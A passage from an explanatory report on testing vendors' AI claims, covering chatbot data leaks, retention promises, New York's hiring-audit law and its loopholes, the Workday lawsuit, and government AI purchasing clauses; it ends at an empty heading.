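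Bekos and colleagues read the policies only of platforms that had leaked titles, so, like de Laat, they could judge whether companies' statements and behavior were consistent, but not whether the statements predicted the behavior. They had already tested the 21 platforms that did not leak titles, so comparing platforms that promise not to share data with platforms that make no such promise would take fairly little extra work. Someone would only have to read the remaining companies' policies and sort all 42 platforms by what they promised.

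In July and August 2026, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues tested 25 Android apps for therapy and life coaching. Their paper, *What's On Your Mind?* (2026), is slightly more relevant to vendors that rent their models. Fourteen developers disclosed that an outside company's AI processes user data, but only five named the company. The rest used phrases such as "AI services", so users could not look up how the supplier handles their data. All but one of the apps contained a tracking program that the app's policy did not name. Georgiou and colleagues caution against reading this as deliberate misconduct, because developers often reuse code and policy text without checking them.

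For comparison, *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) found undeclared data collection in 22.5% of the 2,187 ordinary Spanish phone apps with usable policies. The therapy apps look far worse, but much of the difference may be because Georgiou and colleagues checked whether a policy named each tracking program, while the Spanish study required only that it mention the category of data the app sent.

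Business software is largely missing from these tests. Bekos and colleagues left out business platforms without free public access. Five of the 25 therapy apps required an access code or an account from an organisation such as an employer, so Georgiou and colleagues could not test them beyond the login screen. An employer that buys a payroll assistant has logins, so a technician could repeat the fictitious-employee test in an afternoon, at least for the traffic that leaves the browser.

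### What a clean test rules out

A test that finds no leaks can only limit how often an assistant might leak, whereas a single leak proves that it can happen. If the assistant leaks on a fraction p of questions, independently each time, the chance of no leaks in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that would still produce no leaks 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

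If 300 test questions produce no leaks, the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. If the vendor's customers ask 50,000 questions a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 500 leaks a month. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 questions without a leak.

| Clean trials | Leak rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
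| 1 | Above 95% |
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation fails for a single trial. It applies to the study by Jazlan and colleagues, who asked each chatbot one question in normal mode. The leaks they found are solid evidence, but a chatbot that passed might still leak on most other questions.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. Software often leaks every time in one situation and never in another, so repeating an action that doesn't trigger the leak won't reveal it. Bekos and colleagues tested nine platforms one action at a time. All nine leaked when the user went back to an earlier conversation, but QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn did not leak when the user asked a question. A tester could have sent QuillBot 300 questions, closing the browser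 after each one, and concluded that the leak rate was under 1%, without finding the leak that occurs when a user reopens an old conversation.

The two chatbot studies, carried out only weeks apart, show how much a result can depend on the set-up. Jazlan and colleagues saw SeaArt send whole conversations to Microsoft Clarity, but SeaArt is not among the platforms where Bekos and colleagues found leaks. Genspark sent the user's exact question to outside companies in the earlier test and only the title in the later one. The companies may have changed their sites in between, and the researchers may have decoded the traffic differently. The questions also differed, and "pregnancy test near me" caused Genspark to load a Google map with the question in the map's address. A buyer should therefore spread a fixed number of trials over many kinds of question and action, and repeat them after each major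 update.

### What "not used for training" and "zero retention" cover

Promises to business customers usually cover a later stage, after their data has left the browser for the vendor's servers and the model supplier. "Not used for training" means that a company won't use the customer's question to adjust a model. "Zero retention" means that a company holds the question and answer in memory only while processing them, then discards them. Each promise covers only the companies it names, and a buyer who confuses the two promises will expect protection that no company has offered.

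| Promise | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| The vendor does not train on customer data | The vendor stores it, and the supplier does whatever its own terms allow |
| The model supplier does not train on customer data | The supplier stores it, for example to look for abuse |
| The model supplier retains nothing | The vendor keeps its own copy and may train on it |

Shrivastava and Gupta (2025), in *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants*, compared how Salesforce and Microsoft handle data retention in their business assistants. They relied on the companies' published literature and did not inspect or test either system. They formally defined retention risk as the likelihood that data persists after processing, but had no measurements with which to calculate it. The comparison is useful as a summary of what the two companies promise.

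Salesforce's assistant, Agentforce, adds relevant customer records to a user's question, using only records the user is allowed to see. The software then replaces sensitive details with placeholders, so that "John Doe" might become "USER_1", and sends the result to a supplier such as OpenAI. Salesforce's agreements require the supplier to delete the data once it has replied. The software checks the reply for offensive content, puts the real names back and shows it to the user.

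Salesforce has written that prompts and outputs "simply disappear," but this describes only the model supplier's side. Salesforce itself can record the original question, the version with placeholders, the reply and any feedback from the user, so "zero retention" does not mean that no copy exists anywhere. It stores these records in the customer's own data store and lets the customer decide how long to keep them there. Shrivastava and Gupta also mention that Salesforce keeps audit and feedback data for 30 days. The records help with accountability, since an auditor could not reconstruct a wrong answer without them.

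Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so customers' questions do not go to OpenAI and customers have one fewer company to trust. Microsoft's standard Azure service for these models keeps data for 30 days by default to detect abuse, but Shrivastava and Gupta report that Microsoft monitors its Copilot assistant in a modified way that avoids such logs.

Vendors that rent models directly are subject to the model provider's data-retention defaults and exceptions, which Shrivastava and Gupta described in 2025. Anthropic kept data sent through its programming interface for 30 days unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement, which did not cover trial features or some other products. Google stored inputs and outputs for 24 hours to speed up replies unless the customer switched this off for each project. When a customer let Google's models consult Google Search, Google kept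 the question, its context and the answer for 30 days, and the customer could not opt out.

The last exception shows how a vendor could break its promise without noticing. Suppose the payroll vendor uses Google's model, switches off the 24-hour storage and truthfully promises zero retention. A year later, a developer turns on Google Search so the assistant can look up current tax rates. Google now keeps employees' questions for a month, but the vendor's web page still promises zero retention. A buyer could ask which of the model supplier's features the product uses, and whether the vendor checks its promise before turning on a new one.

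SAP's and WalkMe's promises about outside models would not cover a visitor-counting program that collects a conversation's title in the browser, because the data it collects never passes through the model supplier.

### Where outside tests stop

Outsiders can see only where a product first sends a user's data. Georgiou and colleagues typed the phrase "PURPLE-CANARY-1234" into the therapy apps to find out where it went. In the five apps they could both use and decrypt, it went to the developer's own servers, and they could not observe what those servers sent on to an AI supplier. They could not read the contents of traffic from 12 other apps, which resisted decryption. Most business products work like those five apps, with the vendor's servers between the user and the model, so a test from the employee's side can't reveal whether a supplier keeps the data.

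Training on stored data is harder still to detect. A tester could plant an invented fact in a conversation and later ask a newer model about it. If the model repeated the fact, that would be strong evidence that someone had trained on the conversation, but the tester would learn very little if it did not, since models do not reproduce most of what they are trained on. The 3/n rule would therefore not apply, however many trials found nothing.

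As with SAP's promise about storage, the remaining evidence is in the companies' own records, which a customer might get access to through contract terms on data. Without that access, the customer has to trust a company's promise not to train on its customers' data.

### When companies change the product or the promise

A company that learns that its product and policy do not match can change either one. Bekos and colleagues reported that, before their study was finished, ChatGPT and Grok had stopped using the trackers that collected conversation information. They notified the other 19 platforms that had leaked information and reported responses from seven. Four passed the report to the appropriate team, two acknowledged receiving it, and one, TheLawGPT, changed the tracker's settings to stop the leak. Since a repair was evidently possible, the other 12 platforms' failure to reply is more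 revealing than the original mistakes, though some may have fixed the problem without replying.

Companies can also change their data promises. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that every major chatbot provider now trains on consumers' conversations by default, after Anthropic reversed its earlier policy in September 2025. The reversal applied to consumer products, and business products typically have stronger contractual and technical protections, so it did not by itself change what a vendor renting Anthropic's model could promise its customers.

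The vendor's business terms cover an employee who asks the payroll assistant about a deduction. If the same employee finds the assistant unhelpful and pastes the payslip into a personal chatbot account, the consumer terms apply, even if the same model answers both questions. An employer that has read only the vendor's promise may not realise that both sets of terms can apply to its staff's data.

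Testing a product against its policy can't predict such a reversal. A company that changes its terms before it changes its conduct passes the test on both dates, but that doesn't help a buyer who relied on the earlier promise. Jazlan and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by citing archived copies of all 20 policies from around the time of their test. Buyers can also save a dated copy on the day they sign. Otherwise, if they later suspect a breach, they may find only the new wording.

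## Hiring software: what happened when claims of fairness had to be audited

Bias in a hiring tool is much harder to detect than a payroll assistant leaking a question, which an employee with a laptop can test for. Bias appears only in the results for many applicants, sorted by sex and race, and employers and vendors hold those records. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have some hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Vendors had been advertising such tools as fair for years, so the law offers a rare chance to see what happens when audit results for those tools must be made public.

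### What vendors claimed in 2019

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examines companies that sell automated assessments of job applicants, such as questionnaires, games and video interviews scored by software. The researchers started with 322 recruitment companies and kept 18 that used predictive methods for screening. Five more might have qualified but published too little for the researchers to tell. In April 2019 they followed every link on the 18 websites, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars. Fourteen of the vendors had 50 or fewer employees, so the study covers small companies, which most research on AI principles leaves out.

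| What the vendor published about bias in 2019 | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A general mention of bias | 8 |
| A claim of legal compliance or of controlling adverse impact | 4 |
| A specific reference to the four-fifths rule | 3 |

A selection method has adverse impact if it rejects one group much more often than another. US federal guidelines from 1978 set out a rule of thumb for spotting this, called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the employer may have to justify its method.

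The vendors published much less about whether their assessments worked. Thirteen gave no information about validation, which means checking that a score is related to job performance, and two said only that they had done it. HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". It explained in some detail how it reduced bias, by removing or reducing the influence of information closely linked to a protected characteristic such as race, but Raghavan and colleagues recorded nothing from it on validation.

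Software that chose applicants by tossing a coin would be useless, but it could satisfy the four-fifths rule because it would select every group at about the same rate. The federal guidelines required employers to prove that a selection method was valid only if it had an adverse impact, so once a vendor removed the disparity, its customers no longer legally needed that proof. A buyer who reads that a tool passes the four-fifths rule therefore learns something about legal risk, but not whether the tool finds good staff.

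Raghavan and colleagues compared claims with published documents and did not request product demonstrations, so some vendors may have done more than they disclosed. A few vendors made outside checks easier. Pymetrics, which assessed applicants through games, released the code for its bias tests, but outsiders would still have needed applicants' results to run them.

### What New York required

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states that the vendor is not responsible for the audit. A vendor may hire an independent auditor and pass the report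 to its customers, but if the tool goes unaudited, the customers who use it are in breach. The city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software companies based elsewhere.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers rent the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. The other swaps the weights of the score and the interview. Only the first employer needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights.

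A covered employer must publish the audit's date and data source, the number of applicants in each group, how often the tool selected them or gave them high scores, and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

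These rules make a fairness claim auditable, unlike a principle, because they specify the control, the tool and the published record. They are weaker on consequences, because the city does not require an employer to act on a bad result, though discrimination laws still apply. The penalty for using an unaudited tool is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day counting as a separate violation.

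### The impact ratio

The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is customarily treated as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look further, especially when the group is small. In an example the city wrote to explain its rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men. The rates are 41.2% and 52.2%, a ratio of 0.79. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such swings but means the audit may not show how the tool treats the smallest groups.

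Some tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. Auditors of these tools calculate the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio would be 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the women's ratio is 0.33.

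### How pooling hides a problem

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's results are even and another's are not.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Employer 2 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both employers pooled | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.8 |

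Employer 2 may publish the pooled figure, which is not below the warning line, even though employer 2's own ratio is far below that line. If employer 1 were ten times as large and selected 500 of 1,000 from each group, the pooled rates would be 50% and 48.2%, so employer 2 could publish a ratio of 0.96.

An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it has given the auditor its own data, but the rules set no minimum share. An employer using the tool for the first time may rely entirely on other employers' results. The companies in the pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

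Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer has 100 male and 20 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 20 male and 100 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Together they select 52 of 120 men and 20 of 120 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.38 times the men's.

The city allowed pooling after vendors and others commented on its draft rules. At a DCWP hearing, the payroll company ADP, which provides such tools, welcomed the change, arguing that separate audits for each employer would duplicate work, burden small and medium-sized businesses and discourage them from using the tools. The point about cost is fair, and a pooled audit is a reasonable way to look for bias in a tool that works identically everywhere. But an applicant needs to know how the tool works at one employer, which has its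 own settings and applicants.

### Few audits, and several reasons for silence

In late 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites and job listings. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students also never submitted applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

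Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply, so this figure of about 5% can't be read as a compliance rate. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

| Why an outsider finds no audit | What that would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | It is exempt |
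| It uses a tool but gives the output too little weight for the law to apply | It is exempt, possibly because it arranged its process to avoid an audit |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law or hasn't found an auditor | It is in breach |
| It has an audit of a tool it still uses and has decided not to publish it | It is in breach |
| It has published the audit somewhere hard to find | It may be in breach, since the law requires clear and conspicuous publication |

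Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These answers may all be accurate, but only someone with access to an employer's hiring process could check them. One employer published an audit, but with a long disclaimer explaining why the law did not cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were more likely to publish favourable results. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with two areas below 0.8. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

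An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Fines of $1,500 a day would total at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. Withholding audits can badly mislead readers. In a hypothetical case, auditors examine 200 tools and find that half have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 40% of the clean audits and 10% of the others, the public sees 40 clean audits out of 50. A reader would conclude that 80% of tools pass, when the true figure is 50%.

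### Inside the published audits

In a more thorough search for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent about 18 months collecting 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Most of their difficulties were practical. New York keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

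At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues counted low ratios rather than audits, so their finding of nine out of 386 and this one can both be true. An audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, and the nine low ones could be spread over as many as nine of the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study. The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that at least one ratio falls below 0.8 by chance. None of the low ratios in the later study came from comparing men with women alone.

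Missing data were a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes of most of them. The city does not allow auditors to guess, so the calculation excludes these applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much they could change a group's selection rate. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate must lie between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). The rate is lowest if all x applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them.

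Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, and another 50 applicants do not state their race. The published ratio is 0.9. If all 50 were black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 63%, higher than the rate for white applicants. On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

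Some audits could hardly have found bias even if the tool was biased. When an employer has too few past results, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for what counts as test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which gives every group roughly the same scores. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. About 16% of reports relied on test data, and for another 9% it was unclear what kind of data the auditor had used.

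Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington also showed signs of pooling. They probably included results from the same underlying analyses, but a reader of only one report could not have known this. Gerchick and colleagues also found that 86% of audits lacked the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

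Companies also used the audits to make broad fairness claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A buyer shown such a report should ask how many of the buyer's own applicants it includes and how many applicants the auditor had to leave out.

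Neither study compared a vendor's fairness claims with its audit results. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data on tools from 22 vendors, so someone could collect those vendors' published fairness claims and test whether vendors with more specific claims had better ratios. The result would apply only to tools whose users had chosen to publish an audit, and published audits skew towards favourable results.

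### The city's inspections

Enforcement could have separated exempt employers from those in breach, because officials can ask questions that job seekers can't. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Some companies may have had more than one of these, and the Comptroller did not establish that each was a breach. City staff had also neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

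The city also relied on complaints, which applicants can rarely make about a tool they don't know an employer is using. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. So an employer that published nothing was unlikely to be investigated.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, likewise report inadequate reviews and little proactive enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Both DCI and DLA Piper sell services to employers worried about enforcement, so their prediction that enforcement will become stricter may reflect a commercial interest, though the figures they report are the Comptroller's.

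The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools. Sam Levine, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has run the department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note, describes more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, with more money and staff. Officials may therefore no longer miss problems at the rate they did before mid-2025.

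### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who believe that a tool discriminated against them can also sue. The most prominent case against a software vendor concerns Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use its personnel software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features and that all of them rejected him. He and three other named applicants allege discrimination based on race, age, disability and, since this year, sex. Workday disputes the claims, and no court has found that its tools are biased.

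Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, follows the case up to November 2026.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The applicants could pursue the claim that Workday acted as an agent of the employers |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over could provisionally join together in the age claim |
| May 2026 | Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data on the ground that it controlled them, and its bias tests of one tool were legally privileged |
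| June 2026 | The claims under California law could continue |
| July 2026 | Workday did not have possession of its customers' data either, so it still did not have to hand them over |

The June ruling rested on Workday having its headquarters in California, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. When a judge refuses to dismiss a claim, as in 2024 and again in June 2026, the judge has decided only that the facts the applicants allege would be enough for a case if true, and that they may try to prove them. Headlines about the case "moving forward" are therefore not evidence that the software is biased.

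The 2024 ruling matters to vendors because the case could make them liable, whereas Local Law 144 puts the whole duty on employers. The court contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. The applicants allege that Workday's software itself rejects some candidates and recommends others. By the court's reasoning, Workday may be liable for what its own AI does but not for screening on criteria an employer chose. Likewise, a vendor's claim that "our AI is fair" does not cover the settings its customers choose.

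The privilege ruling is the most useful one for anyone reading such statements. Workday tested for bias in Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match from strong to low. Its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the company does not have to disclose them. This is a legitimate choice and no sign that the results were bad, but it means outsiders could not learn them. A survey of published safeguards could have missed the testing, and telling an applicant that the vendor tests for bias would not help them judge the tool.

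On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to let applicants sue together as a class, and to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

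That comparison is weaker than it may seem, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, with or without AI. The same two outcomes would appear at both kinds of employer even if a tool rejected older applicants more often. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age at both kinds of employer. The applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants had obtained do not include it. A New York audit wouldn't supply those rates either, because Local Law 144 doesn't cover age. An employer could publish perfect impact ratios while a tool screened out everyone over 50.

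The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. They concern who may sue together, so neither will settle whether the tools discriminate. Employers that use these features already have some of the evidence that the applicants' lawyers have failed to get from Workday. Each employer can count how many of its own applicants in each group it advanced with the feature on, and calculate the ratio without pooling. It can do the same for age if it holds dates of birth.

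## Purchasing requirements and certificates

Job applicants can't make a vendor hand over its records, but a customer can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen them. The customer can use this power to turn a principle into a contractual obligation. The usual steps are a questionnaire, a request for documents, a contract clause, a right to audit and a remedy for breach, and each produces a different kind of evidence.

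### "Humans stay in control" in five steps

Suppose the payroll vendor updates its assistant to prepare a correction for the next pay run when it finds that an employer has underpaid someone. The vendor's website promises that "humans stay in control".

The buyer's questionnaire asks whether a person approves each correction before the money goes out. Real forms often start with broader questions. On the State Bar of California's *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026), vendors tick whether they use AI in the product, in internal work that handles the Bar's data, in other internal work or nowhere, and then select the AI's role in each product. The payroll vendor might answer the buyer's question with "Yes, we believe humans must always stay in control," which only repeats the principle, but the buyer would still have a dated answer to a direct question. In US government contracting, a winning bidder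 can face a challenge over a material misrepresentation in its proposal, according to Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026).

Next the buyer asks for the user guide, the list of settings with their defaults, and a sample of the approval log. The buyer might learn from these that the assistant pays corrections under $200 without approval unless the customer changes a setting. The buyer would then know what the product is designed to do, but not whether it works as described.

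The contract clause then replaces the principle with a rule that the assistant may not release a correction of any amount until a named member of the customer's payroll staff has approved it. The vendor must log the amount, the approver, the decision and the time. Signing is mild evidence that the product has an approval step, because a vendor without one would be in breach from the first pay run. The clause also specifies whose staff approve corrections, which SAP's and WalkMe's terms leave to the customer.

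With a right to audit, the buyer can read the log and calculate the breach rate without relying on the vendor. Suppose the log lists 2,000 corrections in a quarter, of which 40 have no approval. The breach rate is 2%. Suppose also that clerks approved 1,500 of the others within three seconds of opening them. Those approvals comply with the clause, but few people would say the clerks had control over the corrections. To find out whether the review catches mistakes, the buyer could plant 50 wrong corrections and block them from payment. If the clerks reject only 12, the review catches about a quarter of errors. The vendor may not be at fault for that, since the clerks work for the buyer.

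The remedy might require the vendor to repair the fault within ten days, refund any money sent in error and let the buyer leave without penalty. It produces a record of how the vendor behaved after someone found the breach. It also affects the earlier steps, because a vendor that loses nothing by a breach has little reason to fill in the questionnaire carefully.

### What public buyers now require

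Governments have written parts of this sequence into their purchasing rules. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies manage money and contracts, issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) in April 2025 and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) that December. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy from, issued a standard AI clause in autumn 2026. The EU offers public buyers model clauses, and the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies founded by San José, California, offers a fact sheet for vendors to fill in.

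| | Status in December 2026 | What the vendor hands over | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Binding on most federal agencies | Access and time for testing, or its own detailed test results | The agency |
| M-26-04 | Binding until December 2027 unless OMB extends it | Four standard items, and more if the agency asks | The agency reads them, but need not test |
| GSA clause | In effect since 19 October, with a formal rule to follow | Notices of breaches and harmful changes, and testing methods on request | The government may test |
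| EU model clauses | Voluntary template, updated in March 2025 | Whatever the buyer writes into the contract | The buyer |
| GovAI fact sheet | Voluntary template | Written answers about the product | The buyer |

M-25-22 has the strongest check. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Independent evaluations must use data the agency has defined itself. That data should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune the product to the test. An agency may let the vendor do the testing, but must then supervise it closely and get results that someone else could verify or reproduce, if practicable. OMB also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet a performance standard before release, which would help when a vendor tests a rented model once and then switches to a newer one.

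When an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, jobs or benefits, the contract must also ensure compliance with OMB's minimum safeguards. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include safeguards for human intervention and a remedy or appeal for the people affected.

But M-25-22 exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Agencies decide by asking whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial uses that don't involve AI. OMB's example is a word processor that suggests text. A payroll suite that thousands of companies buy and that mostly does arithmetic could plausibly qualify too, along with its AI assistant. The rule with the best test may therefore not cover much of the ordinary business software with added AI.

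M-26-04 shows a government trying to turn its own principles into contract terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must now ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
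- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

The model's developer usually writes the first two, so the payroll vendor could meet half of the request by forwarding its supplier's files. OMB accepts that vendors further from the developer will have less information, and that what they can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Agencies may also ask for more, including the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests and the instructions and filters it has added to someone else's model. The question about instructions and filters is optional, but it is probably the most useful one to ask a vendor that rents its model, because it concerns the part the vendor controls.

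OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies have been passing this down to their purchasing staff. The Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on the two principles in May. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for selecting transparency requirements, instructing bidders and wording contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

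GSA's clause covers more ordinary software than M-25-22 does. It applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, and it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. A payroll suite that falls outside M-25-22 could therefore still be subject to the clause. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. Contractors also have seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its guardrails or degrades its answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

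The vendor has to pass duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. If the vendor rents a model that a frontier laboratory runs on its own servers, the laboratory would presumably count as such a subcontractor. If the vendor runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer has no such duty because it never handles the data. The vendor can show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations. These are also statements, though a false one may now have consequences.

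The clause also shows that putting a principle in a contract does not make it auditable. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of comments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

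The government may suspend use of the model at any time. Principles are usually vague, and vendors usually face no consequences for breaking them. This standard is also vague, but the consequences could be severe. Because of that vagueness, other buyers would learn very little from a suspension about whether the vendor had broken a promise.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version for AI that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a light version for everything else. The light version, which would suit many payroll assistants that only explain a payslip, sets out duties on transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* notes that it also encourages suppliers to provide logging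 and technical documentation. A buyer could take most of the approval clause and its log from the template. But the clauses are non-binding, and the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update minor in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He complains that the commentary hardly explains how to use the clauses or fit them into the rest of a contract. Private companies can also use them, and the law firm Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends them as a practical tool for meeting legal obligations.

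The GovAI Coalition began after vendors hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and data use and city staff found that other agencies had the same trouble, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, and by August 2025 the coalition had more than 850. In its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, vendors describe what the product does, how they trained it and on what data, which settings customers can change, and what the defaults are. Asking about defaults is useful because the answer would have revealed the $200 exception.

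### What governments received when they asked

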